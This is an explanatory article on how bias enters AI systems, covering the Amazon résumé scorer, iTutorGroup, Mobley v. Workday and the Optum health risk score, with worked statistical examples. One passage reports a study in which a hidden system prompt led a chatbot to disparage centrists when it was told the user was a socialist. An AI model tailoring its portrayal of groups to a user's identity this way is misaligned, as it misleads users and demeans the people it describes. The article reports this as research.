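# Public cases of bias in commercial AI systems and what they show about how bias enters models

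## What bias means and where it can enter a system

In everyday usage, an AI product is biased if it works less well for some groups of people than for others, or treats or portrays some groups worse. In 2018, for example, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial face-analysis tools performed far worse on images of dark-skinned women than on other faces. Journalists, academics, regulators and litigants have documented similar differences in software that screens job applicants, scores criminal defendants, selects patients for extra care and generates pictures.

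Most of these products contain a *model*, which is software that has learned a pattern from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples are its *training data*, and if the model's job is to predict something, the outcome it learns to predict is the *label*. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) argues that "biased data", which people often blame for unequal results, is too coarse a diagnosis, and illustrates this with two imaginary projects. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. In the second, her colleague builds a model to pick lab technicians from their résumés, using people's ratings of earlier candidates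 as the label. His model marks women down, so he too adds more women, but nothing changes. More data helped the first model because it had lacked examples, whereas the hiring model had learned from ratings that disfavoured women, and the added ratings had the same skew.

### Disparity, error, stereotype and discrimination

The word "bias" has technical meanings that are wider than the everyday one. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as any systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups. All sorting software needs bias in this sense to work, so the report uses a separate term, "unfairness", for harmful results. In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction, whereas random errors cancel out on average.

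Four narrower terms are more useful for taking a case apart.

- A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups, before anyone has judged its cause or fairness: a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one district and 45% from another.
- An *error* is a wrong output, whoever it concerns: the model turns down someone who would have repaid.
- A *stereotype* is a fixed association between a group and a trait or role: language software links "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
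- *Unlawful discrimination* is a legal conclusion: an employer rejects a candidate because of her sex, and a statute forbids it.

Any of these can occur without the others. A self-driving car that consistently mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants makes errors, but as ISO/IEC notes, they harm nobody as long as the car avoids both. A university that mostly hires people with the relevant qualifications produces a disparity that few would call unfair. A stereotype can demean a group even if no particular person loses a loan or a job because of it. Errors raise a question of bias when their rate differs between groups. One common measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags. Reporters found in 2016 that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had a higher false positive rate for Black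 defendants than for white ones.

A *biased output* is a result that differs systematically between groups in a way that someone has reason to call unfair or inaccurate. That reason needs stating each time. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference that someone has chosen.

US law offers one standard for identifying bias. It recognises two main categories of discrimination, which NIST, the US standards agency, summarised in 2022. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, which is unlawful if the rule lacks sufficient justification. For example, a résumé filter that rewards unbroken years of service marks down carers who are returning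 to work. If most of those carers are women, unbroken service becomes a *proxy* for sex, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A screen that passes 50% of men and 35% of women fails that test because the ratio is 0.7.

The federal government is now retreating from this doctrine. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, violate the Constitution. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective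 alternative with a smaller gap. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends a stricter test that requires a screening tool to measure what the job requires.

The DOJ opinion leaves the statute unchanged, and people can still bring private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. A disparity can therefore support a private lawsuit even when federal agencies decline to pursue it.

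### The path from task to product

Suresh and Guttag follow a hypothetical loan-approval system from its design to its use, and they locate seven sources of harm along the way.

The team begins by deciding what to predict. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy, but nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the team uses a recorded outcome instead, such as whether earlier borrowers repaid. It also picks the inputs, perhaps income, occupation and debt history. *Measurement bias* arises when these stand-ins reflect the real quantity poorly, or reflect it differently for different groups. Arrests, for example, are a poor measure of crime because people in a community that police patrol more heavily are arrested more often for the same conduct.

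*Historical bias* arises when the data describe the world accurately, but the world itself, past or present, leads the model to harmful results. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, uses image search as its example. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. A search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts, but people could still object that it reinforced a stereotype. Better data cannot settle that disagreement, because the two sides differ on what the results should be compared with.

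Next, the team gathers data. *Representation bias* arises when the sample includes too little of some part of the population, so the model works poorly for those people. The team may have sampled the wrong place (Boston, for a product it will sell in Indianapolis) or reached only some of the people it meant to reach. Even a sample that matches the population can have this problem. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has little data about pregnancy to learn from. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used by researchers, drew about 45% of its images from the United States and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan.

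Training adjusts a model so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, as measured by an *objective* that the team chose. *Learning bias* arises when modelling choices, including the choice of objective, widen the gaps in performance between groups. For example, when engineers shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, it tends to stay accurate on common cases but lose accuracy on rare ones. *Aggregation bias* arises when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago found that some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper, which a general-purpose language tool would have misinterpreted.

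Before release, the team tests the model on examples held back from training, and often on public *benchmarks*, shared datasets that companies use to compare their systems. *Evaluation bias* arises when the benchmark does not represent the people the product will be used on. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a tool could perform badly on them and still score well. For example, if a group makes up 5% of a test set, and the system fails on 30% of that group but only 1% of everyone else, overall accuracy still exceeds 97%.

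The next step is tuning, when somebody has to choose the cut-off for approval on a loan model's score, which typically runs from 0 to 1. A stricter cut-off approves fewer people who would default but refuses more who would have repaid. The choice can also change which group bears more of the errors, yet none of the seven definitions mentions this step.

*Deployment bias* arises when customers use a product for a purpose its builders didn't intend. For example, some courts have considered scores that predict reoffending when setting the length of a sentence, which is a different question from whether to release someone before trial. Decisions made with the product also affect the data collected next. When a bank refuses a loan, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records don't show which refusals were mistakes.

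Suresh and Guttag also write this path as a chain of functions, which shows why the hiring project failed. Let *X* and *Y* be the true inputs and the true outcome, such as a candidate's experience and ability. A sampling function *s* selects the people who enter the data. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into the recorded versions *X′* and *Y′*, such as a résumé and a rating. The model learns a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, an evaluation function *k* grades it, and a function *h* combines its output with outside information to produce a decision. Adding more women to the hiring data changed *s*, but the fault was in *t*, which still applied to every new record. By this reasoning, a remedy for one function works only if the others are sound.

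The seven sources of bias overlap, and one product can have several. Suresh and Guttag use COMPAS as an example of measurement bias, because its inputs include arrests, and they use risk scores of the same type as their example of deployment bias.

### Stages that the framework leaves out

The loan model does one task and learns from one table of past borrowers. A chatbot or image generator is built in more stages. In *pre-training*, its maker trains it on vast amounts of text or images, much of it from the web. In *post-training*, the company adjusts the model's behaviour with further examples and human ratings of its answers. Finally, it adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that users normally do not see. Maghool and Ceravolo include pre-training, fine-tuning, human feedback and prompt design in their 2026 list of stages. Suresh and Guttag, writing before ChatGPT appeared in late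 2022, did not list them separately.

Their categories can be extended to cover part of this. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers are a kind of label, so measurement bias can describe raters who reward a skewed answer. A system prompt fits less well because it is neither training data nor an objective, and a company can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the model.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions in the system prompt, which users normally do not see, change how six commercial models describe people. They identified the user by one of 50 demographic descriptions, such as "socialist" or "Christian", either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked the model to describe each of the 50 groups, and measured how much the negativity of a description varied with the user's stated identity. In five of the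 six models, it varied more, on average, when the identity was in the system prompt. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of helping to maintain worker exploitation; when the user's message gave the same identity, it described them neutrally. However, the system prompt also instructed the model to answer in keeping with the user's identity, and the user's message did not. The experiment therefore shows that an unseen instruction can change how a product portrays people, but it cannot separate the effect of the instruction's position from the effect of its wording.

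Post-training also does not reliably erase what a model learned earlier. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of openly available language models from different points in their training. The study recorded which sentence in a pair each model assigned a higher probability, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" or the same sentence with "diligent". In one model, the preference for the stereotype rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, and post-training changed it only slightly. The models were fairly small, and the probability of a sentence is not the same as a commercial chatbot's answer. Still, the two studies together suggest that a product can carry a bias from its earliest training and acquire another from an instruction its maker added last.

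### Who finds bias, and how anyone knows the cause

The people who uncover cases of bias have very different access to the product. Reporters and academics usually work from outside, where they feed a system inputs or collect its past outputs, then compare groups. Reporters sometimes have inside sources too. Regulators can demand records, and plaintiffs can obtain documents through the courts. Companies can inspect everything, but they choose what to publish. Public databases collect many of these reports as *AI incidents*, events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

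In American hiring, two of these channels may be narrowing. Burrows writes that the EEOC had begun to apply existing civil rights law to workplace technology while she was chair, and the agency is now giving up the disparate-impact approach. Employers that stop checking their hiring tools for unintentional bias will have no results to disclose, and the Justice Department's opinion complicates the decision whether to continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

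Finding a disparity does not establish its cause, and the evidence for a cause comes in three grades. In the strongest grade, a cause is *documented* because someone with inside access has shown it or the company has stated it, though a company's statement can be incomplete or self-serving. A cause is *inferred* when outside experiments support it. These are usually *counterfactual audits*, which change only a marker of group membership in the input, such as the name on a résumé, and compare the outputs. If the score changes, the name influenced it, but the audit does not show which stage of development introduced that influence. A cause is *conjectured* when someone has only proposed it.

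The grade applies to the claimed cause of a disparity, not to the disparity itself. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the failures of the face-analysis tools directly. In 2019, Suresh and Guttag wrote that a shortage of dark-skinned women in the training data had "likely" caused those failures. They could point to the make-up of public benchmarks, but they did not show what data the vendors had trained on.

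Yahia and colleagues found evidence for their conjecture that language models pick up stereotypes because the words involved often appear together in the training text. They used *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of *p(a,b)* / *p(a)p(b)*, which is high when words *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict. They calculated it for the stereotyped and the opposite wording of each sentence pair, and compared the difference with the model's preference between the wordings. The difference and the preference were unrelated at the start of training, but correlated consistently from the 2,000th training step onward in both model families the team checked.

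This correlation supports the explanation but does not prove it. Retraining a model on changed data is a stronger test, and the team also compared models whose makers had done this. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. So even though the training text was open to inspection, the evidence about the cause was clearer for gender stereotypes than for racial ones. Makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can usually study only the outputs.

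## Hiring tools that learn from past decisions

Amazon's experimental résumé scorer is the best-known case of bias in hiring software, but outsiders never saw even its outputs. Amazon abandoned the tool before the public knew it existed. Dastin's account in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) relies on five people familiar with the project who spoke anonymously to Reuters.

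### Amazon's résumé scorer

Amazon started the project in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could crawl the web and find people worth recruiting, and its tool rated candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

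By 2015 the company had realised the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as knowing common programming languages, and favoured people who described their work with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". These outputs can be called biased because captaining a women's chess club, rather than any other chess club, is no sign that someone is worse at writing software.

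Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the underlying data, and returned results "almost at random". Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The recommendations were poor enough that the project might well have ended even without the gender problem.

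It is unclear whether Amazon's hiring tool harmed anyone. Reuters's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The Reuters report identifies no applicant who missed out on a job because of the tool. It also gives no scores or pass rates for men and women, so the size of the disparity is unknown.

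### Does a shortage of women explain the penalty?

A shortage of résumés from women produces a penalty only in some designs. Dastin's explanation of the penalty, that most of the résumés came from men, is therefore incomplete, though it has become the usual one.

Suppose a company has 1,000 old résumés, 800 from men and 200 from women, and the two groups are equally able. For simplicity, every woman's résumé contains the word "women's" and no man's does. The company trains a model to predict who was hired, using a standard method called logistic regression. The model gives each word a weight and adds the weights to get the *log-odds* of being hired, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability.

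If 800 men and 200 women applied and the company hired 10% of each group, it hired 80 men and 20 women. The log-odds of being hired are ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.20, for both groups, so the word "women's" gets a weight of zero even though men outnumber women four to one. The women's hiring rate is estimated less precisely because there are fewer women, but chance errors don't consistently favor men. Amazon divided its data among 500 models, so such errors may have been common there.

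Now suppose the company hired 10% of the men but only 5% of the women. The women's log-odds fall to ln(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.94, and the word gets a weight of about −0.75. This cuts the odds of being hired by roughly half. A candidate who would otherwise have a 20% chance now has about an 11% chance. The penalty comes from the hiring decisions, which the model has reproduced accurately. In practice, few women would use the word. If only 40 of the 200 did, and the company hired two of them, the weight would be about −0.65, because the résumés without the word would now include some from women.

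The company could instead train a model without using hiring decisions. The model would learn to tell the company's past résumés from those of a wider population that is half women, and the company would favour candidates who resemble the past ones. The word "women's" appears in 20% of the past résumés and 50% of the wider population's, so 80% and 50% lack it. The model's weight on the word is ln((0.2 / 0.5) / (0.8 / 0.5)) = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. The imbalance in the past résumés is enough to create this penalty, which is larger than the one from unequal hiring rates.

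| What the model learns | Past hiring rates | Weight on "women's" |
|---|---|---|
| Who was hired | 10% of men, 10% of women | 0 |
| Who was hired | 10% of men, 5% of women | −0.75 |
| Likeness to past applicants | Irrelevant | −1.39 |
| Likeness to past hires | 10% of men, 10% of women | −1.39 |
| Likeness to past hires | 10% of men, 5% of women | −2.08 |

The remedy depends on which model the company uses. Adding 600 women's résumés, so that both groups numbered 800, would remove the penalty in the model that measures likeness to past applicants. In the model that predicts hiring, the penalty would stay at −0.75 if the company had hired the added women at the same 5% rate. Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring project runs into this problem.

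The Reuters report does not state which design Amazon used, and its evidence is mixed. The plan to crawl the web for people who had never applied suggests a search for résumés like those Amazon already had. But the models gave little weight to common programming skills. A model that compared past applicants with the general population would have given those skills a lot of weight, because they distinguish IT applicants from other people. The low weight makes more sense if the model compared IT applicants with one another, for example the hired with the rejected. Insiders described the penalties and the source of the data, but exactly how the data led to the penalties is an inference.

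### Why deleting words does not delete sex

Amazon's edits dealt with particular terms, but many other inputs can act as proxies for sex. A model may start to use one of them only after its makers remove another.

Suppose 240 of the men and 20 of the women who applied to the company used the verb "executed", and the company hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women whether or not they used it. As long as the model's input includes the word "women's", which in this example identifies every woman, the model gives "executed" a weight of zero.

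The engineers then delete "women's" and retrain the model. The company hired 9.6% of the 260 people who used "executed" (24 men and one woman) and 8.8% of the other 740 (56 men and nine women). The verb now helps predict hiring because people who used it are more likely to be men, and its weight rises from zero to about 0.10.

That bonus is small, but Amazon's models recognised about 50,000 terms, and clues from several terms can combine. In this example, men use the verb three times as often as women, so seeing it raises the odds that the writer is a man from 4:1 to 12:1. Three such words, if they occur independently of one another, would raise the odds to 108:1.

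The engineers could instead set the weight of "women's" to zero without retraining. That would stop the model from shifting weight to new proxies, but proxies it already used, such as the names of women's colleges, would keep their effect. Deleting every term related to sex is hardly practical either, because some also describe relevant experience. A better check is to compare the rates at which the finished model selects men and women. The tester needs to know the applicants' sex to do this, even if the model is not given it. In the example, women's hiring rate is half of men's, well below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies have used.

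### An age limit in the code: iTutorGroup

Hiring software can also discriminate without learning anything. In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to tutor students in China online. The agency alleged the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting the allegations.

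If the allegation is right, the bias entered because someone wrote age limits into the program. Removing the rule would remove that bias, whereas Amazon's engineers could not be sure they had found every proxy. The case is often grouped with AI discrimination, but the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. That is true only if a fixed age filter does not count as AI.

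The difference between programmed and learned bias also matters legally. A programmed age limit is disparate treatment, while a model that learns to prefer certain verbs is more likely to be challenged as disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Challenges to learned bias in hiring therefore depend increasingly on private plaintiffs.

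### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent of these plaintiffs is Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, describes the plaintiffs' argument that the college's name could have indicated his race, much as a women's college indicates sex.

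Other applicants have joined him, and together they allege discrimination against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They propose a cause similar to the one in the Amazon story, claiming that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it favors applicants who resemble current employees. Workday disputes this.

Whether that explanation is possible depends on the tool. The US District Court for the Northern District of California discusses two tools in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract the skills in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If that is all it does, it has no past hiring decisions to copy, though it could still recognise skills less accurately in some people's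 résumés than in others'. The plaintiffs' allegation about the Workday Assessment Connector is more direct. They say it detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday told the court that this product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but introduced no evidence of this.

#### What the judge has decided

Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case proceed, but her rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. Workday has filed several motions to dismiss, a type of motion that Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls "a legal 'So what?'" The defendant argues that the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true. A judge who denies the motion has not found that any of those facts are true.

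In July 2024 Lin held that Workday could plausibly be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. She contrasted it with the maker of a spreadsheet program, which takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the program to filter out applicants over 40 by date of birth. Workday's tools, on the plaintiffs' account, do take part, because they recommend some candidates and reject others. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that Lin applied the same distinction in May 2025, when she let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. The group includes people whom Workday's AI screened, but not those whom employers screened only on their own criteria. Under this reasoning, an employer that set an age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup would be responsible for it.

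The May 2025 decision also required little proof. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the standard at this stage as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the decision only meant that other applicants would be notified of the case and could join it.

The ruling of 22 June 2026 deals with proxies. One plaintiff alleges that Workday's tools can detect signs of ill health in a job history. According to HR Dive, the alleged signs are employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which the plaintiffs link to conditions such as cancer and asthma. Lin refused to dismiss the claim that the software can weed out applicants through such "proxy indicators", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed claims under California law because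 Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there.

The judge let the proxy allegations stand because they fell within the permission she had earlier given the plaintiff to amend the disability claim, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In the same ruling, she dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Both decisions were procedural, so neither is evidence about how the software behaves.

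Workday called the claims false and said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That does not fully answer an allegation about proxies. A tool could penalise gaps in employment, which can result from a disability, without receiving any information about the disability itself. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that Workday's tools do this.

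#### The missing data

To win their disparate impact claim under the age discrimination law, the plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The best evidence would be the scores the tools gave to similarly qualified applicants of different ages, and what happened to those applicants. So far the plaintiffs have had trouble getting this data.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. When the plaintiffs asked for its bias-testing data, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the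 plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Some subpoenaed customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. According to Strydom, the court also found in July that Workday did not possess the applicant data, because it is in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely.

The magistrate judge ordered Workday to produce federal filings about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. The filings could help show whether Workday knew of demographic disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicants' scores, since the makeup of a workforce also depends on who applied and what human recruiters decided.

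The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs lack statistical evidence for the age claim, though nobody has shown that the tools treat older applicants equally.

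Workday also points out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejections alone, because the AI could not have caused rejections at employers that did not use it. The AI could still have had an effect, since most applicants are rejected with or without it and it could make rejection more likely for some of them. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, a hundred rejections in a row would be unusual if the outcome of each application were independent of the others. But a person sends much the same work history to every employer, so a weakness in it, or an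 unfair reaction to it, can count against them each time.

A comparison of older and younger applicants' rejection rates at employers with and without the features would be more informative, especially if it accounted for qualifications. Lin will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027.

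## Choosing what to predict: the health risk score

The plaintiffs in the Workday case have struggled to get the data that would show how its tools treat different applicants. In American health care, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did obtain a commercial product's scores, along with its inputs, its label and the later medical records of the people it scored. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), they reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They traced the gap to the label. The model predicted how much a patient would cost, but hospitals treated its score as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

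The article does not name the product. Wyden (2024), a statement by the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, attributes it to Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, identifies it as Optum's Impact Pro.

### The programme and the data

Health systems use risk scores to choose patients for *care management* programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so the ideal score would measure how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, because the same patient cannot both join the programme and stay out of it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need.

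This model used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

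The team linked risk scores from 2013–2015 to the health records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. It measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions and checked the result against blood pressure and laboratory tests.

Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem. The average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. Black patients' care also cost more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so their slightly higher scores understated how much sicker they were.

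### Calibrated for cost but not for health

A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The answer can depend on which outcome one checks. Let *R* be the risk score, *C* a patient's cost in the following year and *H* the number of active chronic conditions in that year. For cost, the score was close to calibrated:

E[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*C* | *R*, white]

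At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. For health, the score was not calibrated:

E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, white]

At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients' conditions were also more severe. At the same score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from other research that a blood pressure difference of this size implies 7.6% higher mortality, and the HbA1c difference 30% higher mortality.

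The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the team compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

A simplified model shows how the cost gap turns into a health gap. Suppose a white patient's annual cost is *C* = *a* + *bH*, and a Black patient's is *C* = *a* + *bH* − *d*, where *b* is the cost of each condition and *d* is the shortfall in spending. If Black and white patients with the same score have the same average cost, then:

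E[*H* | *R*, Black] − E[*H* | *R*, white] = *d* / *b*

If *d* is above zero, a score calibrated for cost cannot also be calibrated for health, even if its cost predictions become more accurate.

Suppose two patients, one Black and one white, will each have four chronic conditions next year. Let *a* and *b* both be $2,000, and round the shortfall up to $2,000. The white patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $8,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, a perfect cost model admits the white patient and leaves out the Black patient, who would need a fifth condition to qualify. A model that correctly predicted the number of conditions would give both patients the same score.

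The score counts as biased because the programme was meant to serve patients according to their health needs, and equally sick patients did not have an equal chance of getting in. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, this is measurement bias, because cost reflects need differently in the two groups.

The researchers documented the cause of the bias using the model's inputs, label and outputs, and the manufacturer later confirmed their results on its own data. The reasons for the spending gap are less certain. Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, that doctors may treat Black patients differently, and that Black patients trust the health system less. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital data do not show how much each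 factor contributed.

### What happens when the label changes

To test the label's effect, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The team trained each model on two-thirds of the data, applied it to the remaining third and looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores.

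| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but almost as much avoidable spending, which care management is best placed to reduce. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable cost and illness, and selected more Black patients. A health system that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would therefore have had reason to drop total cost as its label.

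After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used the company's data and did not measure how many more Black patients any hospital enrolled.

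#### The 46.5% figure

The study's abstract states that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure, the study's best known, comes from a simulation, although people sometimes quote it as the result of an actual repair. The researchers started with the patients above the 97th percentile, then replaced healthier white patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

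A real model could not do this, because the simulation used patients' later health, which nobody knows when the hospital assigns places. The procedure also swapped patients only across racial lines, so it never replaced a healthier white patient with a sicker white patient who had also missed the cut. The 26.7% from the model trained on chronic conditions is a better guide to what relabelling could achieve at this hospital, and it should be compared with the 14.1% from the team's own cost model.

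#### Did doctors correct the score?

Doctors had a chance to correct the score, since they knew their patients and could consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each score band at that band's actual enrollment rate. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but with a reported P value of 0.83, the difference could easily be due to chance.

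Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black, so a larger correction was possible with the same pool of patients. Doctors were only partly responsible for the outcome, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they had continuous insurance.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used a different method to test the choice of label in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. They estimated how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). Among those with many predicted chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable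 from zero. This suggests that a cost label groups together Black and white patients who are unlike each other, though the measure does not directly show who is sicker.

### When more information makes a score worse

A hospital that cannot change the label might try to improve the score by adding inputs, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that extra inputs can make a score worse when the label is a flawed proxy. Normally they do no harm, because a well-trained model can ignore the useless ones.

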